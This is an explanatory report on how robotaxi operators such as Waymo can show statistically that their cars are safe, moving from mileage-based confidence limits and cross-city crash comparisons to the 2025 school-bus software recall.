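If a fleet drives n miles without a certain event, its operator can say with 95% confidence that the event happens at most about 3/n times per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without the event is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn). At a rate of 3/n, that chance is e^(−3), or about 5%, and at higher rates it is even lower.

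Dividing three by the human rate gives the number of event-free miles that would support a claim to be no worse than human drivers.

| Event | US rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths (2025 estimate) | 1.10 | 273 million |
| Injury crashes (2024) | 51 | 5.9 million |
| Crashes reported to police (2024) | 188 | 1.6 million |
| All crashes, including unreported ones (2024) | About 400 | 750,000 |

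The death rate comes from NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. The next two rates are calculated from the crash counts and mileage in NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). The last rate uses an estimate from the National Safety Council (NSC), a nonprofit, that there were 13.1 million crashes in 2024, about twice as many as the police recorded.

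*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) contains the best-known calculation of this kind. Its exact formula is n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − r), where n is the number of miles cars must drive without a death to show, with confidence C, that their death rate is below r per mile. With C at 95% and r at the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

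Waymo's 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 would fall just short of the current requirement even if they included no deaths, and they combine driving from five cities and across many software updates. Tesla had announced one million unsupervised miles before it opened in Fort Worth. Even with no injury crashes, that is too few to show that its cars match the human rate of such crashes.

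The table is slightly unfair to robotaxis because it counts each crash once, although many crashes involve two or more vehicles. An operator counts every crash involving one of its cars, so the number of vehicles in crashes is a better benchmark. NSC lists about 3.07 million vehicles in injury crashes in 2024, or 93 per 100 million miles. On that basis, an operator needs 3.2 million miles without an injury crash instead of 5.9 million.

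A requirement of zero deaths would also fail most good fleets. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers has about a 9% chance of driving 273 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 430 million miles. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate a 20% improvement if some deaths were allowed, and found that it would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of success. The equivalent for injuries is 161 million miles, which would have taken their hypothetical fleet more than seven years and now takes Waymo about nine months.

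The rule of three treats all miles alike, whatever the driving conditions. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car driving safely from the Empire State Building to Times Square at 6 p.m. on a weekday. Under the rule, the same trip at 3 a.m. on empty streets counts equally as evidence of safety. An operator that needs miles quickly therefore has a reason to collect them where they are least informative.

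### Why a step cannot rest on its own fatality record

Before an expansion, an operator has no driverless miles under the new condition. It may have supervised miles, but never enough to draw conclusions about deaths. Fifty cars that each drive 100 miles a day in a new city cover 1.8 million miles a year, so they would need about 150 years to reach 273 million miles.

Building a fatality record for a narrower condition takes more total driving. If wet freeways at night make up 1% of a fleet's driving, the fleet has to drive 27 billion miles in total to collect 273 million miles in those conditions. The only practical way to build such a record for a new condition is to expand into it and carry the public for years, so anyone who approves the expansion beforehand has to rely on other evidence.

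### Substitutes and their weak points

Simulation costs the least per mile. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes replaying recorded drives with new software in control, and the company was already simulating millions of miles a day in 2020. When the new software acts differently from the old software, other road users might react differently too. For example, if a pedestrian crossed after the recorded car slowed down, but the simulated car keeps going, the simulation has to predict whether the pedestrian would still step out. Waymo acknowledges that its models of such reactions are uncertain. A simulator also contains only conditions that somebody recorded or imagined, so it is a poor tool for finding gaps in the ODD.

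Closed-course tests use real brakes and sensors, and Waymo runs them partly to check that its simulator reproduces manoeuvres such as hard braking. But staff choose which hazards appear and how often, so the tests can show that a car stops for a dummy on a wet road, but not how often it will meet a person on a wet public road.

Supervised driving on public roads exposes the car to real surprises, but when the specialist behind the wheel takes over, nobody finds out what the car would have done. Waymo therefore simulates the seconds after the takeover. This is more believable than simulating a whole trip, although those seconds are the ones that matter most. Specialists also hide problems other than crashes. They can immediately drive a hesitant car out of a dark intersection, so supervised miles would have given little warning of the queue for remote assistants during the San Francisco blackout.

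Near misses, a kind of leading indicator, are the most tempting proxy for crashes because they are common. A standard measure of a near miss is time-to-collision, the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are closing. A car 20 metres behind another vehicle and travelling 5 metres per second faster has a time-to-collision of 4 seconds. Weng and colleagues point out that this measure assumes both road users keep their speed and direction, which people in mixed traffic mostly do not.

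Converting near misses to crashes is a bigger problem. An operator that counts 400 near misses in a million miles knows their rate to within about 10%. If human drivers have one injury crash per 800 near misses, the operator might use that ratio to predict 0.5 injury crashes per million miles. But if its cars have one per 200, the true figure is 2. The ratio could easily differ, because a car that never detects a cyclist does not brake or swerve and may go straight from normal driving to a crash. Only crash data can confirm the ratio, and an operator has few crashes to count before a launch.

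Expert reviewers have to combine all this evidence, and they can be badly wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as systems that assessors wrongly judged safe enough. The same researchers note elsewhere that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket, although its developers had spent heavily on checking it. Reviewers who work for the operator also know what a delay would cost, which could influence their judgment.

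### Letting a small trial justify a larger one

An operator can claim that its cars will probably get through the next few months without a serious crash, which is a much more modest claim than one about their fatality rate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, show how a series of such claims can support a growing fleet. Some initial confidence justifies a little driving, and if nothing goes wrong, the added confidence justifies more.

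Their method is a form of Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior, a probability assigned before the new evidence arrives, and updates it. Choosing a full prior for an unknown crash rate involves a lot of guesswork. Their conservative version asks for only one number, P, the probability that the system has no fault that could cause a serious crash, and assumes the worst about everything else. After n miles without a crash, the chance of driving another k × n miles without one is at least the smallest value of

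[P + (1 − P) × xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

where x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first n miles. Nobody knows x, so the method uses whichever value between 0 and 1 gives the lowest answer. If x is near 0, a faulty system would already have crashed. If x is near 1, its faults are so rare that the next stretch is probably safe too. The worst case lies between them. With P at 80% and k at 3, it is at about x = 0.61, and the answer is 90%.

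An operator with 80% prior confidence that wants a 90% chance of no serious crash can therefore plan up to three times as much driving as it has already completed safely. Bishop and colleagues apply this to test cars that each drive 10,000 km a month:

| Month | Cars on the road | Crash-free vehicle-months so far | Vehicle-months allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | None earned yet |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
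| 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 onwards | 9 | 13 | 39 |

The final allowance of 39 vehicle-months lets the nine cars run for another 4.3 months. The 80% in the example is confidence that the crash rate is no higher than one per 100 million km, because nobody could be 80% sure that software this complex has no dangerous faults at all. Over so short a trial, a rate that low is almost as good as zero.

The first month has no record behind it, so its risk could be as high as 20%, and people on the street bear that risk without having chosen it. An operator's confidence in later driving also depends heavily on its prior, meaning its confidence before counting the driving record. To be 90% confident of keeping a clean record over the same distance again, the operator needs a prior of 67%. It needs 86% for ten times that distance and 89% for a hundred times, where the clean record adds almost nothing to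 the prior.

Fast growth uses up the allowance quickly. In another example, an operator runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten more every month. The period covered by the allowance falls to about 10 months. If the operator instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period never falls below 15.4 months.

All these figures assume that the chance of a crash stays the same from one stage to the next. If the allowance for the nine cars is based on driving in dry weather, it no longer applies once the operator adds rain. The operator has to start again with one car in the rain, unless it can show that the change makes driving no more dangerous. In that case it can count the old record, which can only overstate the risk.

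*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example where the new setting is easier, with adverse scenarios making up 9% of driving instead of 14%. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it only to 89.9%. Most expansions move into a harder setting, where evidence from the old one should count for even less.

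A record without failures can also become less convincing as it grows. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops the assumption that tests are independent. Conservative confidence in the system then rises, peaks and falls towards zero as failure-free tests accumulate. One explanation is that a very long run without failures may mean the tests keep repeating each other, as when a taxi drives the same sunny streets every day.

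The method suits a small pilot much better than a large service. A single serious crash erases all the confidence built up so far, which is reasonable for nine cars. But at one serious crash per 100 million km, a fleet that drives as much as Waymo's would have one about every 15 weeks on average. An operator of that size cannot plan on having none, so it has to estimate how many to expect.

### How Waymo decides

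Waymo has published more about its decisions than most operators have. Its 2020 paper describes setting performance criteria before each new software version or ODD expansion, giving the most weight to severe crashes, and then using expert judgment to combine the results. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) incorporates this approach into a safety case, which aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk", the car industry's usual definition of safety. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the 12 criteria Waymo applies.

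| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, inadequate functions, incomplete specifications and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and the harm that could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement has passed its tests |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to dangers that other people cause, compared with a model such as an alert, sober driver |
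| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human rates |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in test scenarios and in traffic |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Scenarios likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
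| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", with deadlines for resolving them |
| Field safety | New hazards found in service, and whether to suspend it |

Each criterion has an owner, who proposes targets and reports on how the new release performs. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation and makes the final decision. No criterion automatically outranks the others. The board rarely rejects a release over one failing indicator, though single events have blocked whole deployments.

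The board also sets limits on a release. It can leave out an ODD attribute such as denser fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage, and divide that mileage among cities. To explain the last measure, Favarò and colleagues note that an ODD may include downpours up to a certain intensity, but one city may get more of them than another. These limits resemble the bootstrapping approach, although Waymo does not say it uses Bishop and colleagues' formula.

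Waymo does not publish the numbers it uses to judge readiness. The 2025 paper includes no targets or benchmarks, and one criterion ranks scenarios by a frequency printed as "X%". The 2020 paper describes the collision-avoidance scenarios and metrics as proprietary. A separate internal team writes the safety case and another internal reviewer checks it, but nobody outside the company has a formal role. Waymo (2025) acknowledged that the industry has not agreed on how to determine readiness.

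Without knowing the targets, an outsider can check that Waymo considered a problem but not whether its targets were strict enough. The 12 criteria covered stranded cars seven months before the blackout, and differences in rainfall between cities eleven months before the floods in San Antonio. Either the targets were too loose or the predictions were wrong, and an outsider can't tell which from the published papers.

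### Three tests for permission

Even if every number were public, people could disagree about which safety test the cars should pass. The most popular test requires the cars to cause less harm on average than human drivers. Engineers call this a positive risk balance, and *Risk Management Core* (2023) mentions it as one way to define acceptable risk. A stricter test allows no unreasonable risk in any situation the operator knows about. Another requires that no group of road users, such as cyclists, ends up worse off.

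An invented expansion in the river town shows how they can conflict. The operator wants its taxis to use the bridge at all hours. In tests, the taxis avoid other cars well, but on the bridge after dark they often detect unlit cyclists too late. The table gives the injuries expected over 100 million miles of trips. In the last column, human drivers make the night trips across the bridge and taxis make the rest.

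| People injured | Human drivers only | Taxis at all hours | No taxis on the bridge at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| In cars | 40 | 15 | 18 |
| On foot | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| On bicycles | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 24 | 26 |

Opening the bridge at all hours easily passes the test of average harm because injuries fall by more than half. It fails the group test because twice as many cyclists get hurt. It also fails the test of known situations if three of the four injured cyclists are unlit riders on the bridge at night, where human drivers would have hit one. The operator knows about this danger and could avoid it by closing one road to its taxis after dark.

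Closing it protects the cyclists, but total injuries rise from 24 to 26 because human drivers take over the night trips. Someone who cares only about the total should oppose the closure. Most people would probably accept three more injuries in cars and one more on foot to spare two cyclists, who gain nothing from the taxis, but that is a moral judgment that driving more miles cannot settle.

Each test has a weakness. The comparison with the average depends on which human drivers the operator chooses. For example, NHTSA attributes 30% of US road deaths in 2024 to alcohol-impaired driving. Removing that share of deaths from the benchmark, while keeping all the miles, would raise the 273 million miles in the first table to about 390 million. The test of known situations doesn't cover unknown ones, and someone still has to define "unreasonable". The group test becomes impossible to pass if critics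 keep dividing people into smaller groups, because a few groups will do worse by chance.

Waymo says it uses both average results and behaviour in individual situations, and rejects a choice between them. It also assesses results for vulnerable road users separately, but the targets depend on the context, so this does not amount to a promise that no group will be worse off.

An operator can apply the tests at different times, because they need different amounts of data. Crash counts would be little help with the cyclists, because even if the taxis were no worse than human drivers, who injure two on average, they would still injure four or more about 14% of the time. Repeated trials with an unlit bicycle on a closed course could expose the weakness in days, before the bridge opens. The operator can compare the taxis with average human drivers only after the opening, so it needs a mileage cap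 in the meantime. If the first cap were a million miles and the taxis were ten times as dangerous as human drivers, they would injure about five people before the operator had to stop and review the results. A million miles without an injury would rule out anything worse than about six times the human rate, which would justify raising the cap but not removing it.

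## Whether a safety record from one city counts in the next

When an operator opens in a new city, it has driven most of its driverless miles elsewhere. Waymo began carrying the public in Denver based on a crash record from five warmer cities. An operator that relies on such a record is using a crash rate measured in one mix of conditions to predict the rate in another.

### Reweighting the old record

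If the operator knows its crash rate under each condition, it can adjust for a different mix:

predicted rate = p₁ × r₁ + p₂ × r₂ + …

Here p₁ is the share of the new city's miles driven under the first condition, and r₁ is the crash rate measured under that condition in the old cities. Suppose an operator's cars have 2 crashes per million miles in rain and 0.5 in dry weather. Their overall rate is 0.56 in a city where 4% of miles are driven in rain. The formula predicts a rate of 0.8 in a city where 20% are driven in rain, even though the cars drive no worse in either kind of weather.

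The formula, like the weighting that Li and colleagues use, fails if the new city has a condition that the operator has never sampled. For example, leaving out the term for snow amounts to assuming that the cars never crash in snow.

It also fails if the rates for the same conditions differ between cities. Rain on steep streets with poor drainage may be more dangerous than rain in Phoenix. The operator can split "rain" into "rain on hills" and "rain on flat streets", but each narrower category then has fewer miles of data.

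### A record with few freeway miles

An invented example shows how much the mix of roads can matter. An operator has driven 50 million miles, 5% of them on freeways, without a certain type of serious crash. By the rule of three, its pooled upper limit is 0.06 such crashes per million miles. It now wants to open in a city where 40% of the driving will be on freeways.

| Road type | Crash-free miles | Upper limit per million miles | Share in the new city | Contribution to the new limit |
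|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeways | 2.5 million | 1.2 | 40% | 0.48 |
| Other roads | 47.5 million | 0.063 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Both | 50 million | | 100% | 0.52 |

The new limit is nearly nine times the pooled one. The cars may be safe on freeways, but 2.5 million miles are too few to show it. Each of the two separate limits has at most a 5% chance of being too low, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence, as does the total of 0.52.

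Two of the researchers behind the bootstrapping method found a way to keep the confidence at 95%. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, start from the fact that both rates are very unlikely to be at their limits at once. If they were, the operator would have expected three crashes on freeways and three elsewhere, and the chance of seeing none of the six is about 0.25%. Their bound therefore allows three expected crashes in total and assigns them all to the condition where they would do the most damage in the new city:

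upper limit = the largest value of (p / t) × ln(1/α)

For each condition, p is its share of driving in the new city and t is the crash-free distance already driven under it. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3. Freeways give 0.4 / 2.5 × 3, or 0.48 per million miles, and the other roads give 0.04, so the limit is the larger value, 0.48. This is eight times the pooled limit because the freeway share of driving is eight times as large in the new city as in the old record.

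In effect, only 6.25 million of the 50 million miles still count: all 2.5 million on freeways and 3.75 million on other roads. Another 17.5 million crash-free miles on freeways would bring the limit back to 0.06, but the same number on city streets would leave it at 0.48.

Bishop and Povyakalo wrote their paper for the systems that shut down nuclear reactors, where engineers can easily add tests of a rare event. In their example, 3,000 clean tests support an upper limit of about one failure per 1,000 demands on the system, but only six of those tests cover one rare type of demand. If that type rises from 0.2% of demands to 10.2%, the limit rises to 40 per 1,000. With 300 extra tests of the rare type, the limit after the same change would be about 2 per 1,000. A robotaxi company can't add freeway miles so easily. The calculation also assumes that the failure rate under each condition stays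 the same, and it gives no useful limit for a condition with no miles.

### Human drivers differ from street to street

The human crash rate also depends on where people drive. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars spend more of their time than the average driver on busy streets where people crash more often, so the county average is too strict a benchmark for them. In *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024), Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, correct for this by applying the reweighting formula to human drivers. They divided three counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres, calculated the human crash rate in each cell, and weighted it by Waymo's mileage there.

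The correction raised the benchmark for crashes reported to police by 38% in San Francisco, from 5.86 to 8.08 vehicles per million miles. It raised the benchmark by 14% in the Phoenix area and 21% in Los Angeles. For serious injuries, the correction was 47% in San Francisco but close to zero in Los Angeles.

The benchmark changed as Waymo's service grew. Its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a south-western neighbourhood where people crash less than average, so the correction lowered the benchmark at that stage. The benchmark rose as Waymo expanded, most recently into the dense north-east, and then levelled off. An operator whose crash rate stayed flat through such an expansion would have become safer relative to the people driving the same streets. In Arizona, Waymo's early fleet drove only in the suburb of Chandler, where the correction was about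 1%, so its record came from an easier area than the wider Phoenix service area.

The time of day matters too, though less. Waymo drove 40.5% of its San Francisco miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for all traffic. Adjusting for the hour raised the benchmark by 7% for crashes reported to police and by 16% for crashes that set off an airbag. Chen and colleagues couldn't adjust for place and hour together because the public mileage data for individual roads are yearly averages. They also had no data on how much people drive in severe weather.

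Most of these corrections make Waymo look better, and Waymo's own staff made them. But the staff used public data on human crashes and mileage, and the same method made the company look worse when it drove mainly in the Sunset.

Outsiders can't compare crash rates between cities for operators other than Waymo. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. They knew of no company except Waymo that had published its mileage by location. They also criticise studies that compare a local fleet with a national average, because the average includes driving on rural roads and freeways that the fleet never uses.

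### Waymo's results in five cities

Waymo publishes crash rates for each of the five cities where it has driven enough to compare. The table covers 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. All rates are per million miles, the benchmarks include the correction for location, and the 95% intervals are calculated from Waymo's mileage and rates.

| City | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes, Waymo | Injury crashes, human benchmark | Serious-injury crashes, Waymo | Serious-injury crashes, human benchmark |
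|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 (0.42–0.74) | 1.95 | 0.01 (0.00–0.06) | 0.10 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 (0.50–0.87) | 6.71 | 0.02 (0.00–0.09) | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 (0.66–1.12) | 2.49 | 0 (0–0.05) | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 (0.26–0.93) | 3.25 | 0 (0–0.18) | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 (0.33–1.67) | 6.44 | 0 (0–0.43) | 0.22 |

For injuries of any kind, even the top of Waymo's interval is far below the human benchmark in every city. For serious injuries, the evidence is strong in the three largest services and weak in Atlanta. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having no serious crashes.

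In June, Waymo (2026) presented its Atlanta results as evidence that its performance stays consistent when the surroundings change. Carol Flannagan, a professor at the University of Michigan's transport research institute, said the consistency across locations helps support the conclusions.

The five cities allow a rough test of this. Waymo's injury crash rates range only from 0.52 to 0.86, while the human rates range from 1.95 to 6.71. A prediction for a new city could therefore use either Waymo's crash rate in other cities or its percentage reduction from the human rate. For Atlanta, the first method, based on the other four cities, predicts about 6 injury crashes and the second about 10. Waymo had 7, which is consistent with both predictions.

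Waymo had 58 injury crashes in Los Angeles, while its crash rate elsewhere predicts about 41 and its percentage reduction elsewhere only about 24. The actual count is still far below the 167 expected of human drivers. The benchmark may explain part of the discrepancy, because Waymo applies one national correction for unreported injuries, and police in Los Angeles may miss more of them than police elsewhere. Counts of airbag crashes depend less on what people tell the police. For those, the percentage reduction elsewhere predicts 14 in Los Angeles and Waymo had 19, a difference that could easily be chance.

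The types of crash also affect what carries over. Waymo reports these for all five cities combined:

| Injury crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

Waymo's advantage is greatest at intersections and much smaller in rear-end crashes, which make up almost half of its injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across every company that files federal reports, without using mileage. Its findings on intersections and single-vehicle crashes are consistent with the Waymo results.

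An operator's largest reductions are in crashes with crossing traffic, which freeways don't have. The reduction on city streets would therefore probably overstate the reduction on freeways. Waymo's published results exclude freeway driving, but its researchers have now prepared separate human benchmarks for the two road types, which Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues describe in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*.

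### An insurer's view of the same record

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) accepts that crash rates per mile are better evidence than crash counts, but argues that a comparison is only as reliable as the match in geography, operating conditions and ODD. Insurers face this problem because they must set a price for a city before there are any claims there. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, used 648 Waymo crashes from San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin to work out how an insurer might set that price.

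Jang predicted the number of crashes in each of four cities from data on the other three. A single pooled rate did much worse than a model that lets cities differ, with a total score of −133 against −28. A higher score means that the forecast gave the actual number of crashes a higher probability. The pooled rate did worst on Phoenix, which had 2.9 crashes per million miles, compared with 5.6 overall.

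The study counts every reported crash, including very minor ones. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Such minor collisions may vary with parking and traffic more than injuries do, and the injury rates in Phoenix and San Francisco are much closer together than the overall crash rates. Jang's figure of 10 crashes per million miles in Austin is probably too high, because it is based on an assumed 7.3 million miles there over 11 months, while Waymo's totals imply about 10 million in the first half of 2026 alone.

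Jang then forecast three cities from their similarity to the original four:

| City | Most similar city in the record | Median forecast per million miles | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | Austin | 0.98 | 0.20–3.9 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 1.18 | 0.14–8.3 |
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.68 | 0.05–11.3 |

The medians are well below the rate in any of the four original cities, so they are a poor guide to what an insurer would pay. The width of the ranges is more informative, because it shows that even after more than 100 million miles, the model could not predict within a factor of ten how often the cars would crash in a new city. Jang calculates that it would take about 12 cities to show reliably whether this measure of similarity improves on a simpler one.

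The measure compares roads, land use, population and past crashes, but not weather. It leaves Denver looking much like Austin and Phoenix, so an insurer would need another source of information about Denver's snow.

### Waymo's case that cities are becoming more alike

Waymo agrees that cities differ, but its November 2025 announcement of driverless operation in five more cities said that the local nuances its software has to learn are "becoming fewer with every city". This is plausible, because software that has learned to handle cyclists in San Francisco doesn't have to learn this from scratch in Austin, and the common surprises should turn up in the first few cities.

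Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains how the company tries to make its software general. Waymo has replaced many specialised programs with a few large models, which learn what is relevant from all its data instead of following rules that engineers wrote for particular cases. A slower model that combines vision and language helps interpret unusual scenes, such as an officer's hand signals at a collision. Engineers can simulate rare events, with traffic that reacts to the car, before the fleet encounters them. Waymo uses each problem found on the road in further training, and every city receives the improved software.

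In the last of the ten lessons, Waymo writes that driving without a human reveals "novel situations" that human supervisors or simulations might hide, which is less reassuring for a company entering a new city.

Waymo has not published a count of local nuances for any city, and a falling count could have other causes. All five cities in the November announcement are in Texas or Florida, and a company that enters similar cities one after another should expect to find fewer new nuances in each. The heavy tail would also lower the count, because short periods of test driving miss the rare differences. Waymo could make its claim testable by reporting how many software or map changes each city needed before launch, and how many failures after launch had a local cause.

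### Floods, snow and local signs

San Antonio was one of those five cities, and two Waymos ended up in floodwater there within weeks of its public launch. Reweighting by the share of wet miles would not have predicted this, because the risk per wet mile changes with the place. Waymo had driven in rain elsewhere, but the danger in San Antonio came from where the water collected and how fast the road was.

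Waymo's safety page states that the five cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its crash rates nor the human benchmarks cover driving in snow. According to *Waymo’s next-gen robotaxi is ready for passengers*, Satish Jeyachandran, Waymo's vice president of engineering, has said that the newest version of its system allows the company to enter places with "extreme winter weather". Support for that claim has to come from winter testing, since 271 million miles without snow provide almost no evidence for it. If Waymo keeps its cars off snowy roads in Denver, as its ODD requires in California, snow will cause fewer crashes and more cancelled trips.

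A car can read every sign correctly and still break a local rule. In most American cities, drivers may turn right at a red light unless a sign forbids it, but in New York City they may do so only where a sign allows it. A car that had learned the usual rule would find no sign at a New York junction and turn illegally. The junction would look like thousands in the car's record, but its safe driving at those junctions would be irrelevant. Developers can easily fix this by storing the rule in the map, provided they know about the difference.

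### Comparing two domains before a launch

Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, has developed a method for finding such differences systematically. It is meant for a company that is taking an already assured vehicle into another domain, for instance from Japan to Europe or from a warehouse to the public road. The method has three steps:

1. Engineers describe both domains in a structured model, and link each element to the hazard analyses and safety requirements that depend on it.
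2. They assign the elements to abstract concepts that both domains share. "Humans at Risk", for example, could cover a warehouse worker in one domain and a pedestrian in the other.
3. Software compares the two models and lists the elements and requirements that need attention.

Suppose the river-town operator uses this method before opening in a town in the hills.

| Condition in the hill town | Closest match in the river town | What the operator still needs |
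|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians at crossings | The same condition, with plenty of miles | A check that people there behave in much the same way |
| Rain on 30% of miles | Rain on 10% of miles | More wet miles, or acceptance of an upper limit up to three times as high |
| Trams | Buses, under the concept "large vehicles" | New tests, because a tram cannot swerve and may need longer to stop |
| Snow | None | Winter testing, or an exclusion and a safe way to end trips |

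If the engineers file trams and buses under the same concept and don't compare them further, the software may treat the tram as already covered. The method can also find only differences in features that engineers have included in the models. Comparing San Francisco with San Antonio would have flagged flooded roads only if someone had included an entry for water on the road. Fraunhofer IESE, which sells the method as a service, has built a prototype and refined the approach in projects with industry, but gives no figures for how many differences the method finds or misses.

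## What must be tested again after a software update

Updating the software can weaken an operator's evidence even if the service stays in the same city, because crash rates, test results and simulations all reflect the version of the software used to produce them. After an update, the cars may behave differently in some of the conditions the ODD covers, even if it lists the same streets, speeds and weather as before.

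### Why an update is hard to confine

In conventional code, engineers can often trace what a change affects. If they edit the function that sets the wiper speed, a search will show every function that uses it. The effects of changing a learned component, such as a neural network that classifies objects, are harder to trace. Retraining changes many of the network's numerical weights, and nearly every output depends on the same weights. Adding pictures of scooters to the training data may also change how the network classifies a cyclist in fog.

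A better average score can hide new errors introduced by an update. Suppose the old network gets 1,000 of 100,000 test scenes wrong and the new one gets 800 wrong. The new network makes 20% fewer errors, but it may have fixed 500 old errors and introduced 300 new ones. If many of the new errors involve children near the road, the update may have made the car more dangerous.

A change can also cause trouble in a part of the software that nobody touched. The planner, which decides what the car does next, relies on predictions of what other road users will do. Its rules may work well only because the old predictions rarely triggered them in the wrong situations. This seems to have happened when Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses in 2025.

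### The release of August 20, 2025

According to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, every US state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that has stopped on a two-lane road without a median. Waymo's cars also had an older feature that kept them from blocking "priority vehicles" such as public buses and school buses. On August 20, 2025, Waymo issued a release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. In its recall report to NHTSA, the company describes how the two combined:

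1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. The new prediction method led the car to conclude that it was in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The older feature told the car to clear the way.
4. The car drove on while the bus was still showing its stop signals.

The fault occurred only when the new predictions and the older feature were used together and the vehicle encountered a stopped school bus. Tests of the new predictions alone might well have shown an improvement, and tests of the older feature would have shown that it still worked as written.

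The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On September 22, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known one. In October, its engineers investigated why cars were passing school buses more often, and found the fault. On October 30, a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. The fix reached the cars in stages from November 5 to November 17, which was eight weeks after the first known event.

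On December 2, after the work was finished, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, dated from September 25 to November 14, and to no collisions.

### Violations after the fix

The best public record comes from Austin's school district, Austin ISD, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses. Its letter of November 20, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five occurred after November 5, when Waymo assured the district that it had updated the software, and in one a student was still in the road.

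Those five are weaker evidence against the fix than they look, because some or all of the cars may still have been running the old version. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 to November 14, three days before the staged release ended. But Waymo received another citation on December 1, two weeks after it had told the district that the update was complete, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025).

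By mid-January the district's total was 24 violations. Five in about six school weeks is a little under one a week, so the update may have helped. But the numbers are small, and the size of Waymo's Austin fleet may have changed.

The fix may have removed only one of several causes. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman doubts Waymo's explanation because many of the videos show cars that never visibly slowed, let alone stopped and moved off again. The explanation also fits poorly with the Atlanta incident that prompted the first federal investigation. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children getting off, and turned left around it. Atlanta's schools told Blad they had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any came before August 20, the release cannot have caused them.

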